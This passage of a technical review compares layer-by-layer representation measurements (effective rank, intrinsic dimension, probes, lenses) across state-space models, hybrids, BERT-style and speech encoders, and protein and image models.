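| Mamba2-2.7B | SSM | 0.488 | 0.180 | 36.0% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | SSM | 0.479 | 0.455 | 93.1% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | hybrid | 0.536 | 0.160 | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | hybrid | 0.489 | 0.413 | 82.9% |

The SSM average combines two groups with very different results. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, whose update rule corrects what the state already holds instead of only adding to it, keep over 92 per cent. The other seven average about 45 per cent. A lack of attention therefore does not by itself cause late compression. Adding attention does not prevent it either, since Mamba2Attn keeps slightly less than the attention-free Mamba2.

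Most of these models differ in training data as well as design. Pythia, Mamba, Mamba2 and Mamba2Attn are more comparable because all four were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and the contrast between Pythia and the other three is as strong as any among these models. Mamba still differs from Pythia in using the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, where Pythia uses two, and this could affect the last layers in particular.

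To test whether the recurrence forces the compression, Hoang and colleagues replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, using three standard schemes. The transformers' average final rank fell from 0.416 to between 0.073 and 0.233, while the SSMs' rose from 0.274 to between 0.654 and 0.705. Most SSMs therefore learn late compression. Two of the schemes also randomised the SSMs' token embeddings, which might have inflated their rank, but the third kept the trained embeddings and gave much the same result.

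These figures do not contradict the compression valley in transformers. The share kept compares only the peak with the last layer, so it would not reflect a fall and recovery between them. Effective rank also responds less than matrix entropy to a single giant vector. Hoang and colleagues took the last measurement after the model's final normalisation and the earlier ones before it, so the last step is hard to compare with the rest.

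### Attention concentrates the variance

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) pools about 500,000 token vectors from 1,500 texts instead of analysing each text separately. In Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, the first principal component accounts for a large share of the variance. In Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, the variance is spread much more evenly, and effective rank is higher than in the matching transformer at every depth except the end. Consistent with this, Hoang and colleagues' peak is higher for Mamba-1.4B (0.558) than for Pythia-1.4B (0.470).

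Jamba2, a three-billion-parameter hybrid, allows the same comparison within one network. After each attention layer, the first component's share of the variance jumps and effective rank drops, and both drift back over the Mamba layers that follow. One sentence in the paper reports that a third measure, of how evenly the variance is spread, rises after attention, but that would mean the opposite and is probably an error. All of Jamba2's layers were trained together on the same data and objective, so differences in training cannot explain these changes. This is the best evidence so far that attention concentrates the variance.

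Massive activations are a likely mechanism. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers hybrids with 3 to 24 Gated DeltaNet layers per full-attention layer. When attention layers are rare, huge values appear as isolated spikes just before each one, on the first token and the first full stop. As attention layers become more frequent, the spikes join into plateaus that resemble the pattern in a full-attention model. In Jamba2, however, the jump comes after the attention layer. The order is uncertain because the models and measures differ, and reading the stream one block off would shift the jump.

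Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found an even starker contrast in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*. They ran short inputs through four transformers and Mamba-1.4B and averaged the token vectors of each input. In the transformers' middle layers, two directions held 98 to 99.8 per cent of the variance between inputs. In Mamba, two directions held 10 to 20 per cent through the middle of the network and 56 per cent at the last layer.

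Averaging probably exaggerates the difference. In three of the four transformers, the first token always had the longest vector. If that vector is extremely long and nearly the same in every text, it dominates each average, though less so in longer texts. The averages would then line up along a direction that mostly reflects text length.

Still, these studies and Skean and colleagues' flat curve all indicate that Mamba lacks the mid-depth compression found in transformers. Most SSMs compress near the output instead.

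The results in *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) seem to conflict with the even spread, but they describe the recurrent state inside a Mamba-130M block, not the residual stream. Vectors from this state pointed in almost the same direction for unrelated sentences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A probe on these vectors put all 1,043 sentences of a grammaticality test in the same class.

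Probes using averages of the model's token outputs were usable. These averages had a cosine similarity of only 0.453 across ten unrelated sentences, but 0.9966 on a benchmark of sentence pairs. Vectors can have both high cosine similarity and evenly spread variance, because a component shared by every vector raises all the cosines, but principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the mean.

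It is less clear whether Mamba has attention sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) shows that Falcon-Mamba-7B's hidden attention is spread fairly evenly in layer 1 but concentrates heavily on the first token by layer 60. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut the link from the first token to the last, nine layers at a time. This noticeably changed GPT-2's predictions but not those of the Mamba models.

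Both findings can be right. Hidden attention weights do not sum to a fixed total, so a large weight on the first token does not reduce the weights on other tokens. Removing that large weight may have little effect if the first token's contribution is not useful for the answer.

### What is readable in the middle layers

No one appears to have published a nearest-neighbour intrinsic dimension (ID) profile of Mamba. The rise in ID that Cheng and colleagues found in transformers, which is one half of the abstraction peak, therefore remains untested in models without attention. Effective rank is a global measure, so it cannot replace a local nearest-neighbour estimate.

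The closest thing to a test is a comparison of neighbourhoods. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens in Pythia and in Mamba, and counted how many the two models shared. The overlap was high at equal relative depths, and the neighbourhoods changed in parallel with depth. Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched Mamba's after about 4 per cent of Pythia's training, while Pythia's overall spread of variance took about 25 per cent to settle. The overlap makes a similar ID profile plausible but does not guarantee one, because two sets of points can share neighbours and still differ in dimension.

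The dominant direction in transformers also seems to matter little for how much information they hold. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz passed single vectors through a narrow autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs its input, and put the reconstruction back into the model. At a given autoencoder width, the damage to the output was similar in both families at every depth except the last layer, where Mamba was far more sensitive.

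Individual features also match at similar relative depths. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. A sparse autoencoder describes each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and a feature from Pythia's layer l usually had its closest match near Mamba's layer 2l. Matched features had an average correlation of 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 between two Pythias with different random seeds. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, so these results are stronger evidence about basic processing than about abstraction.

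Gabriel and colleagues' results for whole texts are less clear. They ranked the distances between texts in each model and correlated the rankings between models. Agreement was weakest in the middle of the network (0.33 to 0.45) and recovered to about 0.65 at the last layer. But Cheng and colleagues found close agreement between different transformers where intrinsic dimension peaks, which is also mid-network. The choice of vector may explain the conflict. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's vector, whereas averaging over tokens lets very large first-token vectors distort the result, most of all in a transformer's middle layers.

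Layer updates are also similar in Pythia and Mamba models. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) approximated each layer of several models from both families with simple maps that act on one token at a time. In both families, these maps reproduced the direction of the update almost perfectly. The approximation was often worst in the intermediate layers. Replacing a layer with its approximation usually changed the model's output more when the approximation was poor.

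Hoang and colleagues' probes provide direct evidence on readability. In one task, the input was 35 key–value pairs followed by a query for one of the keys, and a linear probe on the last token predicted which of 11 positions held the answer. In the other, the probe predicted which of seven positions held the document with the answer. Across 21 models and both tasks, accuracy always peaked before the output layer, and in 35 of the 42 cases it peaked between one-third and two-thirds of the depth.

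Most of the drops after the peak are too large to be noise. On the key–value task, accuracy in Mamba-2.8B fell from 70.7 per cent at layer 41 of 64 to 47.1 per cent at the final layer. In Pythia-2.8B it fell from 99.8 to 85.9 per cent.

Attention affects how much information probes can recover more than it affects the layer where they recover it. The average peak on the key–value task was 94.2 per cent for transformers, 99.0 per cent for hybrids and 65.0 per cent for SSMs. SSMs did worst when the answer was in the middle of the input, a weakness that Hoang and colleagues connect to the fixed size of the state. With the coefficients held fixed, the matrix of weights that carries information from one part of a text to the next has a rank no greater than the size of the state, while attention has no such limit.

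Models that lose similar shares of their rank within a text can also differ widely in probe accuracy. On this task, Mamba2 and Mamba2Attn both lost about nine-tenths of their peak rank by the output, but the probe's final accuracy was 55.1 per cent in Mamba2 and 90.8 per cent in Mamba2Attn. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports the same mid-depth maximum for most of seven 18-layer models, including one with full attention, one with Mamba-2 and one with Gated DeltaNet.

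So readable information can also peak at mid-depth in models without attention. It is less certain that this peak reflects abstraction, because an answer's position is a different kind of property from grammar or meaning. The most readable layer is also not necessarily the most important one. In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, the probe for a property worked best several blocks after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

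Layer profiles can also change with the task. Jiang trained four-layer models on three artificial problems. In Parity, the model must report at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, it must track the order of three objects as they are rearranged. In Dyck, it must report how deeply the brackets seen so far are nested.

On Parity and S3, the correct answer was hard to read from Mamba's early layers and almost perfectly readable at its last, while in the transformer it became readable gradually. On Dyck, the answer was already as readable as it could get at the transformer's first layer, while Mamba built it up over several layers. The transformer may need only one layer because nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which one attention layer can obtain by averaging over the text.

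Jiang tried to turn the pattern into a predictive rule but did not succeed, and presents it only as an observation. The models were also very small. Still, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any difference between Mamba and transformers that is based on a single task.

### Early layers and the recall of facts

None of these layer profiles directly tests whether Mamba joins word pieces in its early layers. In transformers, a preference for nearby tokens in early layers is a sign of detokenization, but it can't be used as one in Mamba, because every Mamba block has a convolution over neighbouring tokens, whatever its depth. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often stores information about a token in the state only at the next position, and traced this delay to the convolution.

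Experiments on factual recall give indirect evidence. Sharma and colleagues ran Mamba-2.8B on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then ran it again with Pelé as the subject. During the second run they restored a single residual vector from the first and measured how much of the original answer's probability came back:

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

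A value of 0 means restoring the vector made no difference, and 1 means it brought the answer back completely. Across 400 facts, restoring vectors at the last token of the subject's name had strong effects in the early and middle layers. At the last token of the prompt, it had almost no effect up to layer 46 of 64, and then the effect jumped to 1. Pythia-2.8B has strong effects at the same two positions, but the switch between them is less abrupt.

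Mamba gathers information about a name on the name's last token, then moves it to the prediction position about 70 per cent of the way through its layers. Early detokenization would explain why the information gathers on the last token. But recalling a fact about a person takes much more than joining the pieces of a name, so the result is consistent with detokenization but does not isolate it.

Endy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by setting hidden attention weights to zero. They tested 672 facts that all their models recalled correctly. In both GPT-2 and the Mambas, cutting the link from the subject to the last token hurt performance most consistently in the later part of the middle layers. However, GPT-2 depended on the words for the relation, such as "is owned by", in its very early layers, while the Mambas depended on them only in later layers. Architectures can thus differ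 in the order in which they process the parts of a sentence, even when the route from subject to answer is the same.

### The approach to a prediction

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied the logit lens and a refinement called the tuned lens to Mamba and to RWKV, another attention-free recurrent model. The tuned lens first passes a layer's vector through a learned linear map,

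h → A_ℓ h + b_ℓ,

which corrects for middle layers that use a different format from the last one. With this correction, the error of the provisional prediction fell steadily with depth in all the models, as it does in transformers. The plain logit lens gave much worse predictions in Mamba's early layers because it mostly returned the input token. This is a result of using one matrix for both embedding and output, and it does not show that Mamba begins to predict later.

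A model can therefore approach its prediction gradually without using attention. However, a steady fall in error does not establish late sharpening, because accuracy can improve at a constant rate from layer to layer with no distinct final stage.

Another measure does put most of the activity in the later layers. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) scored each Mamba layer's influence by adding up how strongly each token can affect the recurrence's outputs at its own and later positions. The average score in the last third of the layers was 6.3 to 11.4 times that in the first third, depending on the model. However, the score leaves out the gate and the output matrix W_o, so a high-scoring layer may still add little to the residual stream.

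Measurements of Mamba's last layer conflict. Gabriel and colleagues checked how often a text kept the same nearest neighbour from one layer to the next. At the step into the last layer, this rate dropped by 0.31 to 0.59 in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo, but by only about 0.1 in Mamba. It dropped least in Qwen, which is a transformer, so a sharp final reorganisation is not a general effect of attention. Based on their two-dimensional plots, however, they describe all five models as reorganising sharply.

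Hoang and colleagues' measure of how abruptly the vectors change between layers also shows steadier changes in Mamba than in transformers of similar depth. But the effective rank of Mamba's vectors falls steeply towards the output, and its last layer is the most sensitive to compression. These results are compatible if the final layers stretch the vectors along a few directions while leaving most of each vector's neighbours unchanged. None of these studies plots the entropy of Mamba's provisional predictions layer by layer, so it is still unknown whether its output distribution narrows at the same point.

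## Layer measurements on text and speech encoders

Mamba has no attention, and encoders such as BERT are not trained on next-token prediction, so measuring their layers can show whether the stages depend on either one. If the stages depend on next-token prediction, encoders should lack some of them, most likely the late ones.

### Syntax and semantics in BERT

The idea that layers divide the work is older than the decoder studies. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT for eight kinds of linguistic label, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). For each task they trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the score:

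Δ(ℓ) = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ−1),

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ),

where the sums start at layer 1. They also gave a probe access to all layers at once and averaged the layer numbers, weighted by how much the probe relied on each.

Parts of speech came first on both measures, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The measures differed on absolute depth. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the probes with full access relied mainly on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early layers resolve easy examples using shallow statistics. The 12-layer BERT had the same order at roughly the same relative depths, as the depth explanation predicts.

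The order holds only on average. In a sentence about someone who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to organisation, meaning the sports team, only after identifying Toronto's semantic role.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results but argued that distance between words explains part of them. For several tasks, the expected layer rose with the number of tokens an example spans. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length band, but the order reversed when dependencies spanning nine or more tokens were compared with named entities spanning three to five.

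Varying the lengths could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks, so the data still exclude most orders. But some of the apparent progression from syntax to semantics may be a progression from short-range to long-range links, since long-range links could simply need more layers.

The choice of linguistic theory matters too. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) points out that the semantic roles in Tenney and colleagues' test follow PropBank, the annotation scheme closest to syntax, and that their other semantic tasks do not fit the same pattern. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of early BERT research, lists further conflicts, such as some studies placing parts of speech in the early layers and another placing them in the middle. Studies agree more about sentence structure, which probes recover best from layers 6 to 9 in 12-layer models and layers 14 to 19 in 24-layer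 models.

Another objection to probes is that the classifier may have learned the property itself. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, avoid this problem by using only the angles and lengths of token vectors. They call a token a repelling magnet if tokens pointing in a similar direction tend to have shorter vectors, and an attracting magnet if those tokens tend to have longer ones. In the early layers of BERT and four decoders (GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B), repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between magnet strength and word type reached 0.8 and declined with depth. Early layers therefore separate function words from content words under both masked-token and next-token training.

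Liu and colleagues also replaced strong magnets in fine-tuned BERT models with zero vectors. Removing early repelling magnets cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91 per cent to below 10 but spared semantic tasks, while removing late attracting magnets had the opposite effect. The two interventions removed different words as well as acting at different depths, which weakens the evidence for early syntax and late semantics. The early magnets were mainly function words, and the late ones in the sentiment model were often words that carried the sentiment. Removing the same words at both depths would be a better test.

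### Which layers transfer best

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) compared layers by how well linear probes performed on a range of linguistic tasks. In the transformers, including BERT, the best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle. Three versions of ELMo give a more controlled comparison because all three were trained to predict both the next and the previous token on the same 800 million tokens. The versions were a two-layer recurrent network, a four-layer recurrent network and a six-layer transformer.

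In the recurrent versions the first layer transferred best, and each higher layer was generally better at the training task. The transformer's last layer was also its best at the training task, but performance did not improve steadily across the layers below it. The pattern across layers differed between architectures trained with the same objective and data, although the networks also differed in depth.

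Fine-tuning experiments support distinct stages less clearly than the probes do. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reset blocks of three BERT layers to random weights before training on 5,000 examples of a task. Nearly all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers when the task was judging whether a passage answers a question. Sentiment classification suffered most when middle layers were reset, and the damage to grammaticality judgments was spread more evenly across layers. A strict syntax-then-semantics pipeline would predict almost the reverse for the question-answering and grammaticality tasks.

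*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison. It probed 25 models on 13 datasets and included ModernBERT, an updated encoder from 2024. The median best layer was at 0.73 of the depth in encoders and 0.54 in decoders, so at first sight the useful layers seem to come later in encoders.

But the decoders were tested only on multiple-choice tasks, and the ordinary encoders were not tested on these. Half of the decoder results also come from a readout named after BERT's CLS token, a special marker at the start of the input. If this readout also uses the first position in a decoder, its vector contains no information about the rest of the text.

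Changing the readout can also shift the best layer by more than the difference between the two families. When Batra and colleagues averaged the token vectors, the best layer across all models fell in the first third of the network in 61 per cent of cases, but when they used the CLS vector, it fell in the last third in 67 per cent. With averaged vectors, the median best layer for classification was at 0.32 of the depth in encoders with standard masked training. An encoder's "best layer" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the readout and the task.

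Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, looked instead at where representations change course. They described each layer by the main directions along which a set of texts varies, treated the sequence of layers as a path, and measured how sharply it bends. (Skean and colleagues' curvature follows the tokens within one layer; this one follows the layers.) For three consecutive layers with distances a, b and c between them, the curvature is

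κ = 4A / (abc),

where A is the area of the triangle with those sides.

| Models | Number | Depth of sharpest bend | Late minus early neighbour retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 13 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Decoder embedders | 12 | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Base language models | 6 | 0.78 | +0.121 |

The last column compares how well consecutive layers preserve each text's nearest neighbours in the last and first thirds of the network. In decoders, the neighbours change less between layers towards the end, while encoders show almost no such trend. Both groups of embedders were further trained to produce text embeddings, so that training alone cannot explain the difference, but the groups also differ in size, data and original objective.

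### Anisotropy and intrinsic dimension

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, compared three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) with a larger group of decoders that included GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. From each layer they took batches of at least 4,096 token vectors, subtracted the mean and calculated the share of variance along the strongest direction:

anisotropy = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ².

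Anisotropy is the largest of the shares used to compute matrix entropy (0.99 in the earlier example with one singular value of 100). It followed a bell-shaped curve in the decoders, peaking in the middle layers, but stayed roughly level in the encoders.

The bell-shaped profile is probably the compression valley inverted. Massive activations could produce both, and subtracting the mean would not remove them because most tokens lack them. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because RoBERTa and ALBERT share BERT's placement of normalisation, which could by itself keep the profile flat. ModernBERT would make a fairer comparison because it normalises before each sublayer, as most decoders do.

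*A Primer in BERTology* summarises other work that found that the average cosine similarity between random words in BERT increases with depth. This does not contradict the flat anisotropy profile because, as in Mamba, cosines can be high even when variance is evenly spread.

Token frequency may also contribute to the difference. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far each token's input embedding moved around its average position during training. In the decoders Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger. The paper suggests masked training and EuroBERT's deliberate balancing of languages as possible reasons. Because these measurements are of input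 embeddings, the link to the layer profile remains a guess.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report intrinsic dimension (ID) only for decoders, and only as an average over all layers. This average rises early in training and then falls, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the ID of Pythia's sequence representations grows with training. The first group sampled the vectors of all tokens, and the second sampled only the last token of each sequence. Neither result shows whether encoders have an abstraction peak.

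### Speech encoders and their training targets

Speech models offer a better test of the training objective's effect, because researchers have trained similar networks with different targets. In wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a vector for each short stretch of audio, called a local feature. A stack of 12 or 24 transformer layers then processes these vectors. During training, some stretches are masked, and the model picks the correct local feature for each from a set of alternatives. HuBERT has much the same architecture but predicts a cluster label for each masked stretch. These labels come from grouping vectors from a middle layer of an earlier model.

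*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) found a sequence in wav2vec 2.0 that resembles the one in text models. Early layers hold mostly acoustic information, and later ones add information about speech sounds, then word identity, then word meaning. The last layers become more similar to the input again.

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) extended the comparison to 11 models in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*. They used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two sets of vectors have in common by finding their most strongly correlated linear combinations. The return to the input was clearest in models that have to recover local features and weaker in those that predict cluster labels, such as HuBERT. Information about speech sounds and words peaked in intermediate layers in the models that recover local features,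 and closer to the output in those that predict cluster labels. In a network with random weights, the representations barely changed from layer to layer.

The smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models learned from the same 960 hours of speech, so training data cannot explain the difference between them. They differ in both loss function and target. An early version of HuBERT used the same type of loss as the later version, but its cluster labels came from simple acoustic features, and its information about speech sounds peaked at a lower layer. Pasad and colleagues conclude that the level of the target may matter more than the form of the loss.

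FaST-VGS fits less well because its later layers also drift back towards the input, even though it was trained only to match speech with images. Pasad and colleagues could not explain this, but the model started from wav2vec 2.0's weights and may have inherited the drift from them.

Fine-tuning gives the most direct evidence that the training target affects the last layers. When researchers fine-tune wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech, its last layers stop reverting towards the input and hold more information about word identity. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review of the field, reports that the change is largest in the final two layers. The architecture, including its residual connections, stays the same, so the new target must cause the change.

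### Rebuilding tokens and late sharpening

BERT's late layers predict the token at a position if it is hidden and reproduce it if it is visible. Standard BERT training selects 15 per cent of tokens for prediction, replaces 80 per cent of these with a mask symbol and 10 per cent with random tokens, and leaves the last 10 per cent unchanged. For an unchanged token, the correct output is the same as the input. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) confirmed that ALBERT, a relative of BERT, learns both to predict hidden tokens and to reproduce visible ones, and that reproduction is generally easier.

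Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that, at visible positions, early layers add context but lose information about the token's identity, which later layers recreate. Practical tests show a similar U-shape. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), BERT's first layers were best for clustering and sentence similarity, and the best combinations of layers also included the last one. Classification worked best, on average, at layer 10 of 12. A token's identity helps when two related texts share words, so its partial return could explain why the last layer is useful again.

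Not every measurement shows a return. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) tested how well the original token can be recovered from BERT's vectors. According to *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), recovery becomes harder as attention mixes the tokens. Looking up the nearest input embedding is a stricter test than measuring information about the token, because a layer can regain that information in a different format. The 2019 study also suggests that the change in BERT's last layers may come from its second training task, which uses only the CLS vector to judge whether two passages belong together.

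At masked positions, the input hides the token, so the model has to infer it from context. *Mask More and Mask Later* (Liao, Thulke and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the vectors at these positions revealed about the missing tokens in a 24-layer BERT-style model. Most of this information appeared within the first few layers, and the rest accumulated gradually. The test covered only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, many of which are easy to guess from their neighbours.

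Liao and colleagues also trained models that processed only the visible tokens at first and added the masked positions two layers before the end. After one of those two layers, the masked positions already held about as much information as at the end of the ordinary model. One layer can therefore transfer most of the information to the masked positions once the visible context has been processed. Prediction was somewhat worse, with a perplexity of 9.3 to 9.5 compared with 7.8 for the ordinary model.

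Information appears in early layers before the prediction settles. *exBERT* (2019) followed a single masked verb, "escape", through BERT. At layer 1 its vector was closest to those of punctuation marks and determiners, by layer 6 it clearly represented a verb, and at the last layer the candidates included "pass", "see" and "hear". *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) applied BERT's output step to earlier layers, with and without a learned linear correction, and found that the predictions changed with depth much as they do in GPT-2. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that late layers are also far better than early ones at predicting hidden tokens in masked diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in masks.

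At hidden positions, encoders approach a prediction gradually, as decoders do, so next-token training is not necessary for this pattern. Rebuilding a visible token is a different operation, because the late layers move back towards the input and there are no competing candidates. In a decoder, the late layers have to move away from the current token, since it is rarely the right answer. Prediction and rebuilding both bring the vector closer to what the training target requires, as also happens in the speech models. Whether encoders also show late sharpening in the narrow sense is as uncertain as it is for Mamba, because the evidence again consists of gradually improving predictions.

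## Layer measurements on protein and image models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most protein language models treat each amino acid as one token. There are only about twenty kinds, so the vocabulary is small, and the training data contain no human language. The ESM-2 models are encoders that, like BERT, learn by predicting masked tokens. If such a model has an abstraction peak, neither human language nor next-token prediction is necessary for one. Image models extend the comparison to training targets as different as class labels, captions and raw pixels.

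### Intrinsic dimension in protein and pixel models

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues ran this test a year before Cheng and colleagues published their study of text decoders. They measured three ESM-2 protein models, ranging from 12 layers and 35 million parameters to 36 layers and 3 billion parameters, and three sizes of Image GPT (iGPT), a decoder that predicts an image pixel by pixel. iGPT shrinks each image to at most 64 by 64 pixels, sorts the colours into 512 groups and reads the pixels row by row, so it resembles a text decoder in nearly everything but its data. Valeriani and colleagues represented each protein or image by the average of its token vectors and used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension (ID) at each layer.

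In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension (ID) rises within the first third of the network to about 20, 25 and 32 in the small, medium and large models. It then drops to between 5 and 7 and stays there for more than half of the layers. It rises again near the output, towards its value at the input. Four other protein models, including ProtBert and ProtT5, have the same three-part profile.

The plateau value hardly depends on model size, even though the vectors have 480 coordinates in the smallest ESM-2 model and 2,560 in the largest. Earlier work that compared aligned protein sequences without a neural network estimated their dimension at 6 to 12. This rough agreement suggests that the plateau reflects how proteins vary, not just the network's design.

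To see where the representations change most, Valeriani and colleagues checked how many of a protein's nearest neighbours survive from one layer to the next:

χ(ℓ, ℓ+1) = (1/N) Σ |Nᵢ(ℓ) ∩ Nᵢ(ℓ+1)| / k,

where Nᵢ(ℓ) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of protein i at layer ℓ. In the first 40 per cent of ESM-2, only about half of the neighbours survive each step. On the plateau, over 90 per cent do in the larger models, and then the neighbourhoods change again near the output.

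The researchers also tested how well each layer places remote homologs near each other. These are proteins that descend from a common ancestor and have similar structures but very different amino-acid sequences. For each of about 10,000 proteins, the researchers took the ten nearest neighbours, excluded close relatives and calculated the share that were remote homologs. This share rises steadily while the ID goes through its peak, reaches about 0.8 on the plateau and falls to 0.4 at the last layer. The practical gain is smaller than these figures suggest, since using a plateau layer instead of the last one to search for each protein's single nearest relative improved accuracy by about 6 per cent.

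The iGPT models have an early ID peak of about the same height (25, 28 and 32), followed by a fall to about 22 near a relative depth of 0.4. In the two larger models, the ID then rises to a second, shallower peak. The share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own class is also highest at a relative depth of 0.4, reaching 0.15 in the small model, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the large one, compared with about 0.003 by chance. The small model has no second ID peak, so class information can be highest at this depth even when the ID does not rise again.

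Valeriani and colleagues compare these models to an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses its input and whose second half rebuilds it. In their account, the early layers spread the data out and rearrange it, then compress it into an abstract description. The late layers turn that description back into particular amino acids or pixels, and abstract information becomes harder to find.

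The order in which the profile forms during training fits this account reasonably well. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak had appeared after 10,000 training steps, while the other layers still looked much as they do in an untrained model. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the ID of the middle layers fell and that of the last layers rose towards the input's. The remaining 470,000 steps changed the curve only slightly. Compression and rebuilding developed together, as expected if the late layers have to undo what the middle layers do. In the largest iGPT, the ID was flat before training, then the early peak formed, followed by the dip and the second peak. Nobody intervened on the layers in these experiments, so the comparison with an autoencoder remains an interpretation of the curves.

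The ESM-2 results matter most for identifying causes. The model never predicts a next token, yet it has an early ID peak, a low-dimensional middle and a last layer that is worse at an abstract task, so none of these features requires next-token prediction. The early peak also cannot depend on joining word pieces, because each ESM-2 token is already a complete amino acid. It might still depend on combining neighbouring amino acids into larger units, a looser equivalent of detokenization.

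The intrinsic dimension measured in ESM-2 describes how whole proteins differ from one another, not how the tokens within one protein differ. The low-dimensional plateau in its middle layers is therefore not the compression valley, and it is compatible with BERT's high, flat entropy.

The results for text are slightly harder to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues could already read abstract properties from layers inside the ID peak, while Valeriani and colleagues found that abstract information was greatest just after it. Texts with the same sentiment were also closest together in Llama 2 70B at the first dip in ID, at a relative depth of 0.3. The difference may come from the tests used, because a trained probe can detect a property while other kinds of variation still determine which texts are neighbours. It can therefore succeed a few layers earlier than a test based on neighbours.

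The early rise in ID is also somewhat uncertain. An appendix to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that if data is stretched enough in one direction, a finite sample looks like a line and has an estimated dimension close to 1. A network that merely shrinks this direction will appear to increase the dimension. Brightness could be such a direction in photographs, and Valeriani and colleagues acknowledge that brightness and image preprocessing can distort the ID. The height of the early peak is therefore less certain than the low plateau in proteins, which has independent support.

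### Which layer serves which protein task

Valeriani and colleagues suggested that the ID profile could be used to find the best layer without labelled data. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues tested this on a much wider range of tasks in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026). They trained simple probes on every layer of 13 models for 15 tasks. The models include five from ESM-2, two from its successor, ESM C, and four that predict the next token (three ProGen2 models and ProtGPT2).

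The last layer was best in 21 per cent of the 186 combinations of model and task with linear probes, and in 16 per cent with nearest-neighbour probes. Accuracy rose almost to the end of the network on tasks about individual amino acids, such as predicting whether each one is part of a helix or binds a small molecule. On tasks about the whole protein, such as predicting its stability or its location in the cell, accuracy usually rose quickly over the first few layers, peaked somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent of the depth, and then declined.

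The best layer varied widely even among whole-protein tasks. Early layers were best for predicting the brightness of fluorescent proteins and the stability of small designed proteins. Much deeper layers were best for recognising a protein's overall fold and predicting whether it dissolves in water. The difference may arise partly because the fluorescence data consist of slightly altered copies of one protein, so a probe may need only the local sequence around each mutation, which early layers already represent.

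Joeres and colleagues think that tasks about single amino acids peak so late because they match the training objective. In their tests, probes for the models' own training task improved almost continuously with depth, both in ESM-2, which was trained to recover hidden amino acids, and in ProGen2, which was trained to predict the next one. After they fine-tuned a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 on six whole-protein tasks, accuracy on these tasks now generally rose all the way to the last layer, and the layers were worse than before at recovering hidden amino acids.

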